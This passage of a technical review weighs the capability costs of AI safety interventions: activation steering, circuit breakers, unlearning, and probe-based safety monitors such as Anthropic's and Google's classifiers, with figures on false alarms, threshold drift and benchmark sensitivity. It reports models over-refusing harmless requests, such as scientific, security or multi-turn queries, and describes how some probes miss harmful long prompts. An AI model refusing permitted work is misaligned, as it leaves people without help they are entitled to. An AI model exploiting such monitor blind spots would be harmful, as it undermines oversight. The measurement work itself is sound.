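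If attention is the cause, the damage should grow with the length of the text, because longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens to attract attention. To test this, the team hid facts in long texts and asked Llama-3.1-8B to find them while steering it to put its answers in quotation marks. With ordinary query steering, accuracy fell from 99.5 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 72.6 per cent at 16,000. The unsteered model scored 97.8 per cent at 16,000. A developer who tested only short texts would have seen almost no loss. This experiment covers one model and one simple behaviour, but the result matters for any product that reads contracts, medical records or code.

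Luo and colleagues' remedy, SKOP, removes the parts of the steering vector that move attention away from important tokens, but only in the 20 per cent of attention heads most at risk. It raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens to 88.2 per cent, which recovers part of the lost accuracy. This improvement is better evidence for the mechanism than the correlation alone. The analysis applies only to vectors added to queries. A vector added to the residual stream, as in CAA, changes the queries, keys and MLP inputs together, and Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

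### Steering without a budget

The same paper compares several steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B without a capability budget. For each method, the team chose the strength with the greatest effect on behaviour and applied vectors at every layer. CAA cut the model's GSM8K score from 75.2 to 14.0 per cent. Raj used CAA on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found an average loss of about 10 points under the 3-point budget. The budget doesn't account for the whole difference, because the behaviours differ and Raj steered only one layer. Still, a budget based on three benchmarks probably does a lot to protect abilities it doesn't cover.

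SKOP did much better than CAA in this comparison, scoring 66.6 per cent on GSM8K. Luo and colleagues describe its overall loss as under 10 per cent, which is true of the average over their four capability tests, but the GSM8K score fell by 11 per cent of its original value.

### What a reduced benchmark suite can establish

Angular Steering, another method in the comparison, rotates activations towards a behaviour instead of adding a vector to them. Its losses were moderate, so it is a useful example of what a small test can detect. A developer might use only 100 questions from each benchmark to save computing time. The table compares the losses Luo and colleagues measured with the minimum detectable difference, without pairing, for 100 questions and for the full tests.

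| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered (%) | With Angular Steering (%) | Loss (points) | Minimum detectable difference, 100 questions | Minimum detectable difference, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 66.3 | 59.2 | 7.1 | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 59.7 | 10.8 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 60.5 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 4.7 |

With 100 questions, the test could not reliably detect any of the three losses. The developer could easily find no significant change on any benchmark and conclude that Angular Steering preserves general ability, even though the model now fails almost 40 per cent of GSM8K problems, up from 25 per cent. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without steering would help, but not always enough. If 15 per cent of the ARC answers changed between right and wrong, the minimum detectable difference for 100 paired questions would still be about 11 points.

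Averaging the three tests lowers the minimum detectable difference to about 10.4 points, slightly less than the average loss of 10.9. A reduced suite can therefore detect a general decline of this size and would certainly detect CAA's collapse on GSM8K. It can't show that steering reduces capability by less than a few points, and it is weakest at detecting a loss in only one ability. The full tests would detect all three losses.

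The scores are averages over four steered behaviours, and a competing team chose the steering strengths for maximum effect. The scores therefore show how much Angular Steering can affect a model without a capability budget. A more cautious setting would presumably affect it less.

### Steering during training

If shifted activations cause the damage, a developer could steer only during training and release the model without the vector. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) compared this approach with run-time steering, using fine-tuning data that gave models unwanted traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Steering the finished model away from a trait suppressed it but lowered the MMLU score, especially at higher strengths. Steering towards the trait during fine-tuning and then removing the vector limited the trait and preserved the MMLU score better.

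Steering a model towards a trait during training can limit how much of the trait it learns. If the added vector already supplies the trait, training needs to change the weights less to produce it. Removing the vector after training then removes most of the trait, and the released model runs on unsteered activations.

The comparison favours steering during training when a developer controls the fine-tuning. This method does not help a developer who discovers an unwanted trait after release and wants to correct it without retraining. The comparison used MMLU to check general capability, so it does not show whether steering during training also avoids the losses in mathematics and long answers that Raj found with run-time steering.

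### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Steering can also make a model less useful without making its answers less accurate. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their list of 67 behaviours includes concision, depth of explanation, showing initiative and admitting uncertainty. For each model, they found about 50 behaviours that steering could reliably change. They steered each of these at five strengths that caused no obvious breakdown in the text, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

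Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, depending on the model, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded a full point on Gemma-3-4B. These figures cover the whole range of strengths, so a moderate setting would have smaller effects. Random vectors changed the scores by less than 0.01 points, so the side effects are unlikely to be noise from the judge.

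About 64 per cent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers more elaborate or more terse and many other behaviours changed along with that. A customer would notice if an assistant stopped explaining its reasoning or began to pad every reply, but a multiple-choice test would not detect either change.

Steering towards one behaviour often affected a second behaviour when steering towards the second didn't affect the first. In other pairs, the two effects had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects when their signs differ. The best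 similarity measure tested explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects.

This also complicates the advice to check a vector's cosine with the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that the cosine strongly predicted harmful answers, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between it and the change in refusal. Their prompts ranged from coding problems to borderline requests, which may explain the disagreement. A high cosine is still a reason to test a vector carefully, but a low one is not evidence that the vector does not affect refusals.

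Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast of side effects. They use unsteered text to learn how a change at the steered layer typically carries through to a later layer, where simple classifiers estimate the score for each behaviour. For the largest predicted side effects, the forecast correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of effects less well. Because about a quarter of these directions were wrong, a developer could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still have to run the steered model to find out what had changed.

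## Probes that read activations without changing them

A probe leaves the model unchanged, so it can't lower the quality of any answer it doesn't interrupt. Users still face false alarms and delay, and the developer pays for extra computation.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic favor keeping safety checks outside the model. They write that building the protection into the model, as circuit breakers do, risks side effects on performance, makes the model harder to patch and complicates its training. If a probe keeps interrupting chemistry students, for example, a developer can raise its threshold the same day, whereas fixing the same fault in a retrained model means training it again.

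### Harmfulness probes and circuit breakers at the same refusal rate

Zou and colleagues compared probes with representation rerouting (RR), training the probes on the same harmful text and retain set they had used for RR. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. Each read the activations at every token of the answer, from layer 16 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama-3. If any token's score passed a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal.

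The team set the thresholds so that each model with a probe refused about as many of the 500 WildChat requests as the rerouted model (RR) did. On Llama-3, the refusal rate was 6.2 per cent for both probes and for RR. On Mistral, it was 3.6 per cent for the probes and 3.4 per cent for RR. The team then measured how often each version produced harmful output, averaged over five kinds of test.

| Harmful output (%) | Original | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | RR |
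|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

RR blocked more harmful output than the probes on both models, although the neural-network probe did better than RR in two of the five tests on Mistral. The true gap may be wider than the table shows. Zou and colleagues point out that the probes faced an easier test, because the simulated attacks weren't designed to get past them.

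RR's benefit comes with changes to the model, including the 1.8-point fall on HellaSwag. On these figures, a developer would choose between an otherwise intact Llama-3 that produces harmful output in about 7 per cent of tests and one that does so in 3 per cent but has lost some measured ability.

Neither would be attractive at this threshold, since both refuse 4 percentage points more of the WildChat requests than the original model. A low rate of false alarms is hard to reach because a single flagged token can end a harmless answer, and the probe has 500 chances to raise a false alarm in a 500-token answer. If the tokens were independent, keeping false alarms to 4 per cent of such answers would mean wrongly flagging only about one token in 12,000. The real requirement is less strict because neighbouring tokens have similar activations.

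### Base rates

Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate probe mostly flags harmless ones. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, a the false-alarm rate on harmless requests and d the share of harmful requests that the probe detects. The number of harmless requests flagged for each harmful one caught is

(1 − π) · a / (π · d).

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe detects 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, or about 11 for each harmful request caught.

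| Harmful requests | False-alarm rate (%) | Detection rate (%) | Harmless requests flagged per harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 99 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 90 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 90 | 444 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90 | 111 |

Better detection hardly improves the ratio of false alarms to correct ones, but halving the false-alarm rate halves it. The 4 per cent row corresponds roughly to Zou and colleagues' probes on Llama-3. Whether 11 to 1 is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Eleven extra checks by a second program take little compute, but eleven unnecessary refusals would annoy customers.

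### Anthropic's measurements on live traffic

Anthropic's first production design used separate language models instead of probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that reads requests and another that reads answers, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A prototype had refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper. The updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is a difference of 19 conversations, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7 per cent.

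The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, puts a linear probe in front of a separate classifier. The probe calculates a score zₜ at each token from the activations of all the model's layers. During training, the program averages the scores over 16 tokens,

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16,

so that one unusual token can't trigger an alarm by itself. The training loss gives each position a weight proportional to exp(z̄ₜ). A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange therefore counts heavily, which suits a system where one alarm can end an answer.

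When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scores the exchange before it can be refused. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, recording what the system would have blocked without blocking it. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, or one in 2,000. The paper doesn't give the number of queries, but sampling error is unlikely to matter, since a million queries would be enough to estimate the rate to within 0.005 percentage points.

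Only about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges ended in a flag. If Anthropic had refused every exchange that the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many requests. The low refusal rate is therefore evidence for using a probe and a classifier together, but weak evidence of how well a probe would work alone.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, 87 per cent lower than with the original system. The paper defines it as the share of all queries, harmful ones included, that were refused. The difference is small. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system detected 90 per cent of those, the refusal rate on harmless queries would be about 0.04 per cent.

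The 87 per cent figure depends much more on the choice of baseline. It uses the 0.38 per cent from the 2025 sample, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design on production traffic.

| System | Computation relative to the older design (%) | Queries refused on production traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, reimplemented | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 |
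| Two classifiers in sequence, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the reimplemented older design, but more than the two systems without probes. The systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so differences of one or two hundredths of a percentage point may come from the traffic. The probe's clear benefit was to cut computation to an eighth of what the two classifiers had needed. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1 per cent to computation if applied to traffic for Claude Opus 4.0.

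A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. Probes should also add little delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expect a simple probe on the prompt to add none, and a second stage to delay only the few requests that reach it.

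In the 2026 paper, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though every classifier was set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat requests. The paper gives no figure for this, but the pattern resembles that of the released circuit breakers, whose effect looked fairly mild on WildChat but much worse on requests close to the subject they were meant to block.

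### Long inputs and security questions in Google DeepMind's tests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes for detecting attempted cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in its Gemini products. The paper reports error rates on test sets, partly drawn from anonymised user traffic, but no refusal rate on live traffic.

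The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The test sets included 33,132 short harmless prompts and 812 harmless coding prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts (%) | False alarms, security questions (%) | False alarms, long prompts (%) | Harmful long prompts missed (%) |
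|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 99.1 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Attention probe in short windows (selected) | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

A probe that averages over all tokens misses nearly every harmful long prompt, because one harmful paragraph barely moves an average over 900,000 tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had seen this weakness and proposed taking the highest value of a running average instead. In Google's test, this method caught nearly all the harmful long prompts but also flagged more than one in eight harmless ones. A long prompt contains many short stretches of text, and any one of them can score high enough to be flagged.

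An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. When applied to the whole prompt, it also missed most harmful long prompts. The version the team selected applies the weighting within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It raised false alarms on 10 of 812 long prompts (1.2 per cent), against 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference within sampling noise. This probe solved most of the problem with long inputs, but a developer who tested only short prompts would have seen little reason to prefer it.

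The selected probe raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions, such as requests to review code for vulnerabilities. That is almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. The published percentages suggest that this set had only about 150 questions, so the true rate could be between about 4 and 12 per cent. If every alarm led to a refusal, a security team that asks such questions all day would often have harmless ones refused.

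Kramár and colleagues accepted this deliberately. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. Because the weights apply to rates rather than numbers of requests, missing one attack counts about as much as flagging 1,000 ordinary requests if one request in 10,000 is harmful.

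A published false-alarm rate depends as much on the choice of threshold as on the probe. Under an earlier version of the formula, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the selected type of probe raised false alarms on only 0.2 per cent of ordinary short prompts and 2.0 per cent of security questions, but it missed 16.7 per cent of short harmful prompts, compared with 8.6 per cent under the later weighting. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the probe would flag about 25 harmless requests for every harmful one it caught under the earlier weighting, and about 77 under the later one.

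Like Anthropic, the team got better results by adding a second stage. The probe referred its uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### False-alarm rates that change after testing

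A probe's alarm threshold, set to give a chosen false-alarm rate, may not give that rate on new data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Thresholds intended to give a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent gave 18.7 to 20.0 per cent on the test data.

The usual summary score, AUROC, can hide such failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.922, yet it detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a product uses only one, usually a strict one. Gao had required at least 40 harmful cases and so treats the evidence as insufficient, but chance is unlikely to explain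 missing all 38.

A probe also has more opportunities for error when it monitors an agent. If each step independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt 4.9 per cent of 50-step tasks. Gao therefore argues for measuring false alarms per task.

Updates to the model cause a further problem, because they change the activations the probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier studies usually tested probes on the same model they were developed for. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates moved the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC changed little, so a check based on AUROC missed most of the failures. Some updates did not cause this problem. For example, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two when Qwen2.5-7B was made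 into a chat model. A developer has to recheck the threshold after every update, including after adding circuit breakers to a model that already has a probe.

### What a live refusal rate leaves unmeasured

A developer can test a probe on real traffic before it affects users, since the probe only has to record its scores. Testing a retrained model this way would require generating a second answer to every request and judging which was better. The evidence for production probes therefore comes from real customer requests and is more direct than anything published for circuit breakers, LAT or RMU. A rate as low as 0.05 per cent could not be detected on GSM8K, where it amounts to less than one problem.

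The developer also doesn't need to repeat every capability test. Like conditional steering, a probe can lower a benchmark score by no more than the share of questions it flags, whereas retraining can affect any answer.

A low average refusal rate across all traffic can still hide frequent refusals for a small group. If toxicologists sent one request in 1,000, a system could refuse half of their requests and nobody else's, and its overall refusal rate would be 0.05 per cent. The same could happen to customers who use a less common language. Neither company's paper breaks down false alarms by profession or language, apart from Anthropic's remark about scientific requests and Google's tests on security questions.

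Measuring the false-alarm rate for such a group takes a lot of data. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold on one agent test. Even if none had set off an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate for toxicologists is below 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless requests from toxicologists with no alarms. A large company probably has that many in its records, but it would have to identify which requests came from toxicologists and have someone check that the flagged ones were harmless.

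## Regressions that the published evaluations could not detect

The experiments behind the main capability claims used similar tests, so they have most of their blind spots in common.

| Method | Largest model | Capability tests | Over-refusal test | Training runs per score | Baseline | Likeness of test data to retain or tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | Six benchmarks, MT-Bench | 500 English WildChat requests | 1 reported | Original model | Retain set is mostly chat, like WildChat and MT-Bench |
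| LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 8 billion | MMLU, first questions of MT-Bench | Harmless requests written by GPT-4 | 3 | Original model, refusal training | Harmless requests imitate the harmful training requests |
| RMU | Mixtral-8x7B | MMLU, MT-Bench | None | 1 reported | Original model, older methods | Unlike the retain set, but both tests guided the settings |
| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | 72 billion | Six benchmarks, direction removed | 100 everyday instructions, direction added | No training | Original model | Same source as the instructions used to find the direction |
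| CAA steering (Raj) | 8 billion | Three protected benchmarks, GSM8K, Wikipedia text | None | No training | Unsteered model | New questions from the protected benchmarks; the other two tests unused in tuning |
| Probe with classifier (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model unchanged | Live traffic | 1 reported | Older classifiers | Real requests |

Apart from the live traffic, nearly all of these tests consist of short English questions answered in a single exchange. Zou and colleagues limit their claim about circuit breakers to single-turn conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues dropped MT-Bench's follow-up questions, the only part of their capability tests with a second turn. Of the six leaderboard benchmarks, only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer. The other five compare the probabilities the model assigns to supplied answers.

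The experiments differ in how well they could separate a real loss from chance. Only the LAT team trained several copies of a model and reported how much the results varied. Only Raj froze the settings, tested them on new questions and then added tests that had played no part in choosing the settings. On one of those added tests, GSM8K, Raj measured the largest average loss of any experiment in the table.

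The last column matters because a retain set best protects the kinds of text it resembles. Zou and colleagues write that their method generally works better when the training data match the areas they want to disrupt or preserve. In the refusal-direction experiment, the harmless instructions used to find the direction and those used to test it both came from Alpaca, a collection of short everyday instructions, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of request.

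### How a forced choice hides refusal

A model that would decline a question in conversation can still answer it correctly in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model, after reading a question, assigns a probability of 0.95 to "I", the first word of a refusal, 0.03 to the correct letter, and less to each of the other three letters. It would almost always refuse if it wrote freely, but the usual scoring program compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so it marks the answer as correct.

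The letter-only multiple-choice format also makes refusal less likely. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two unmodified models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the 3,668 hazardous-knowledge questions of WMDP in two forms. One form listed the four options and instructed the model to reply with only a letter. The other had no options, and the team reworded the 830 questions that depended on them.

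For the multiple-choice form, the team counted a refusal whenever the model's most probable next token, out of its whole vocabulary, was not one of the four answer letters, so refusals could have shown up. For the open form, they sampled ten answers per question from Llama and eight from Qwen and searched them for refusal phrases.

Llama refused to answer in 3,713 of its 36,680 open-ended responses (10 per cent), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3 per cent). Both models almost never refused when the questions were multiple-choice. This was true even of questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended responses. It got those right about as often as questions it had never refused, so the multiple-choice score did not show which questions it would decline to discuss.

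The activations suggest why. The team used each layer's activations to estimate which token each model would output. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter in Llama jumped between layers 15 and 18. On open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. At that layer, activations for the questions Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open form, but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the value of about 0.03 for plainly harmless prompts.

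The instruction to reply with a letter affects refusal more than the options do. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the probability of the refusal word was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but not the instruction. Adding the instruction, in either the system prompt or the user's message, reduced it to about 0.05.

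Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. These results support the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but refusals in Llama remained mostly suppressed, and in Qwen they did not return.

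Neither model had received a safety intervention, and declining a WMDP question is often the right response. The concern for capability testing is a modified model that declines harmless questions about viruses but keeps its MMLU score. The circuit-breaker models that Lu and colleagues trained on multi-turn data refused many more harmless prompts but lost almost nothing on MMLU. However, those prompts were different from MMLU's questions, and neither team put the same harmless questions to a model in both forms before and after an intervention. A hidden rise in refusals on MMLU's own questions is therefore plausible but has not been shown.

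Scoring by letter can also miss damage to written text. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), an experiment on steering models away from social bias, MMLU scores stayed flat up to a steering strength of 2. At that strength, the perplexity of Qwen-7B had already risen by 30 per cent, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by almost a quarter. MMLU accuracy fell only at higher strengths. At a strength of 8, it was 32 per cent, not far above random guessing, and perplexity was nearly five times the original.

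### Losses smaller than the test can detect

The next table shows how large a loss must be for a single comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The first five starting scores are from Llama-3-8B before circuit breakers were applied. The HumanEval and AIME scores come from models in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and the GPQA score is a round figure. For ARC, the table uses the 1,172 questions in Raj's final test, seven more than Madaan and colleagues counted.

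| Benchmark | Questions | Starting score (%) | Minimum detectable difference, unpaired (points) | Paired, 10 per cent of answers change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 78.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 78.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| ARC | 1,172 | 62.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 51.7 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| GPQA | 198 | 50 | 14 | 6.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 59.2 | 15 | 6.9 |
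| AIME | 30 | 50.0 | 36 | Not detectable |

The TruthfulQA figures are rough and probably too high because they come from treating the benchmark's graded scores as right or wrong. On AIME, if only 10 per cent of the answers change, the model can lose at most three problems, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

The tests of harder and longer work are the least sensitive. A claim of no change on MMLU rules out even quite small losses in answering exam questions, but the same claim on HumanEval could be made about a model that now fails one in seven of the programming problems it used to solve. On MT-Bench, the minimum detectable difference is 0.9 points on the ten-point scale if single ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. That is more than any drop reported on that test for circuit breakers or RMU.

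Over-refusal tests have the same limitation. In an unpaired comparison, a model that starts by refusing 2.2 per cent of 500 WildChat requests must refuse about 3.4 percentage points more for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. On the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, with a starting rate of 4.2 per cent, the rise must be about 6.5 points. An assistant could therefore begin refusing one extra harmless request in 50 and still pass both tests.

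The more accurate a model is, the larger the proportional rise in errors that a test can miss. On GSM8K, the minimum detectable difference without pairing falls from 4.5 points at Llama-3's accuracy to 2.4 points at 95 per cent accuracy. But a model at 95 per cent gets only 5 per cent of answers wrong, so its errors could rise by almost half before the test reliably detected a loss. At Llama-3's accuracy, the corresponding rise is about a fifth.

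### Averages over unlike tests

Averaging several benchmarks makes a general decline easier to detect but can hide the loss of a single ability. With k tests of equal size, averaging divides the noise by √k, but it divides a loss confined to one test by k. That loss must therefore be √k times larger to stand out in the average than on its own test, or about 2.4 times larger with six tests. If all six were as large as GSM8K and had similar scores, the model would have to lose 11 points on one of them before the average reliably showed it.

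MMLU averages scores across 57 subjects, so RMU could remove knowledge of virology while lowering the average by 0.3 points. The six-test average likewise obscured the drop in the HellaSwag score after circuit breakers were applied.

A different way of combining scores can make a collapse visible. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, 19 of which steer activations, on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. An AI judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the intended concept (C), how well it addressed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The team combined these as

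O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

with O set to zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent answer that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction has an ordinary average of 1.33 and a combined score of zero.

The team did not apply this formula to all side effects. They report, for example, that one steering method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average loss of 0.12 across their normalised measures. That average could result from a slight decline on every measure or a severe one in mathematics alone.

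Yang and colleagues also used a baseline that most steering experiments leave out, a prompt asking for the behaviour. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without causing larger side effects overall. Comparing a steered model only with the unmodified one can't show whether a prompt would have produced the same change in behaviour with smaller side effects. However, the result covers general concepts, and a prompt may be a much weaker safeguard than an intervention when a user is trying to get round it.

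### Uses outside the standard tests

Tests made up of short English questions miss much of what people do with an assistant. In the table below, a "plausible" loss has a known mechanism or related evidence but no direct measurement. An "untested" use is one that none of the teams named so far measured for that kind of intervention.

| Use | Steering | Retrained models (circuit breakers, LAT, RMU) |
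|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversation | Shown: growing repetition | Plausible: more refusals in later turns |
| Long context | Shown: missed facts | Plausible for RMU; untested for the others |
| Long reasoning | Shown on short calculations; plausible on longer ones | Tested for circuit breakers, but too imprecisely |
| Code and tool use | Untested | No loss shown on short tasks; multi-step work untested |
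| Languages other than English | Shown: weaker relevance and fluency | Untested |

**Multi-turn conversation.** The activations for a new message depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so one alarming word or needless refusal can affect later answers. In a related problem, a steered model repeated itself more and more during Herbster and colleagues' ten-turn conversations.

The evidence on refusals comes from unmodified models. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (*Beyond Over-Refusal*, 2025) wrote 340 harmless single prompts that sound dangerous, and 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, such as a debate for an ethics course. Human raters classified the answers. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9 per cent of the single prompts. In the scenarios, it complied with a little over 60 per cent of the prompts, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70 per cent.

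These figures don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Many of the scenario prompts would be unsafe outside their scenario, so they are harder to judge than the single-turn prompts. The program also supplied the scenario only with the first prompt. For later prompts, the model received only the new prompt and up to four of its own recent answers, and had to infer the scenario from them. A chat product that keeps the whole conversation should do better. Even so, a model that passes a single-turn test can evidently refuse often when a prompt's harmlessness depends on context. A safety intervention could add to those refusals without changing any score in the first table.

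**Long context.** Luo and colleagues showed that steering queries made a model miss facts in long texts that it found in short ones. Models retrained with RMU face a different risk, because RMU disrupts activations after words that were common in its hazardous training text, and a long document is more likely to contain one. Tests of RMU with a targeted term in a short question make this risk plausible, but they do not show how far the disruption spreads through a long document.

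**Code and tool use.** The function-calling score for circuit breakers is only limited evidence that the method preserves tool use. Zou and colleagues averaged two scores from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, one for whether a call has the right form and one for whether it runs correctly. The harmless calls in the retain set came from the same dataset as the function definitions in the harmful training examples. An agent also has to read the results of its calls, notice errors and keep to a plan, and neither score measures whether it can do so over many steps.

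**Other languages.** The main retain sets, UltraChat and Wikitext, are in English, so the retain loss does not directly preserve activations on Thai or Ukrainian text. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers generally reduce harmful answers in six other languages, from Mandarin to Guarani, but they tested over-refusal and capabilities only in English. Over-refusal may also carry over to other languages if the protection does.

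Yang and colleagues tested this directly for steering. They gave steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared them with the unsteered model in the same language. The answers usually expressed the intended concept, as they did in English, but side effects tended to be larger, mainly because the answers were less relevant and less fluent. A developer who checked only for the intended concept would have missed this. A vector computed from English examples presumably encodes some features of English along with the concept, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

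### Interruptions in long tasks

An error rate that is barely noticeable in chat can make an agent unreliable. If an intervention wrongly interrupts a share q of steps, and each step is independent of the others, the probability that it interrupts a task of n steps at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Steps wrongly interrupted (%) | 20-step tasks interrupted (%) | 200-step tasks (%) | 1,000-step tasks (%) |
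|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 63 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 18 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.5 |

The single-request tests can't distinguish between these rows. If a developer runs 500 harmless requests and sees no wrong interruptions, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true rate is still 0.6 per cent. At that rate, 70 per cent of 200-step tasks would be interrupted.

The same arithmetic applies to the tokens of a long chain of reasoning. If an intervention caused a mistake at one token in 100,000, and any such mistake made the final answer wrong, it would spoil 0.2 per cent of 200-token answers, too few to detect on GSM8K, and 18 per cent of 20,000-token answers.

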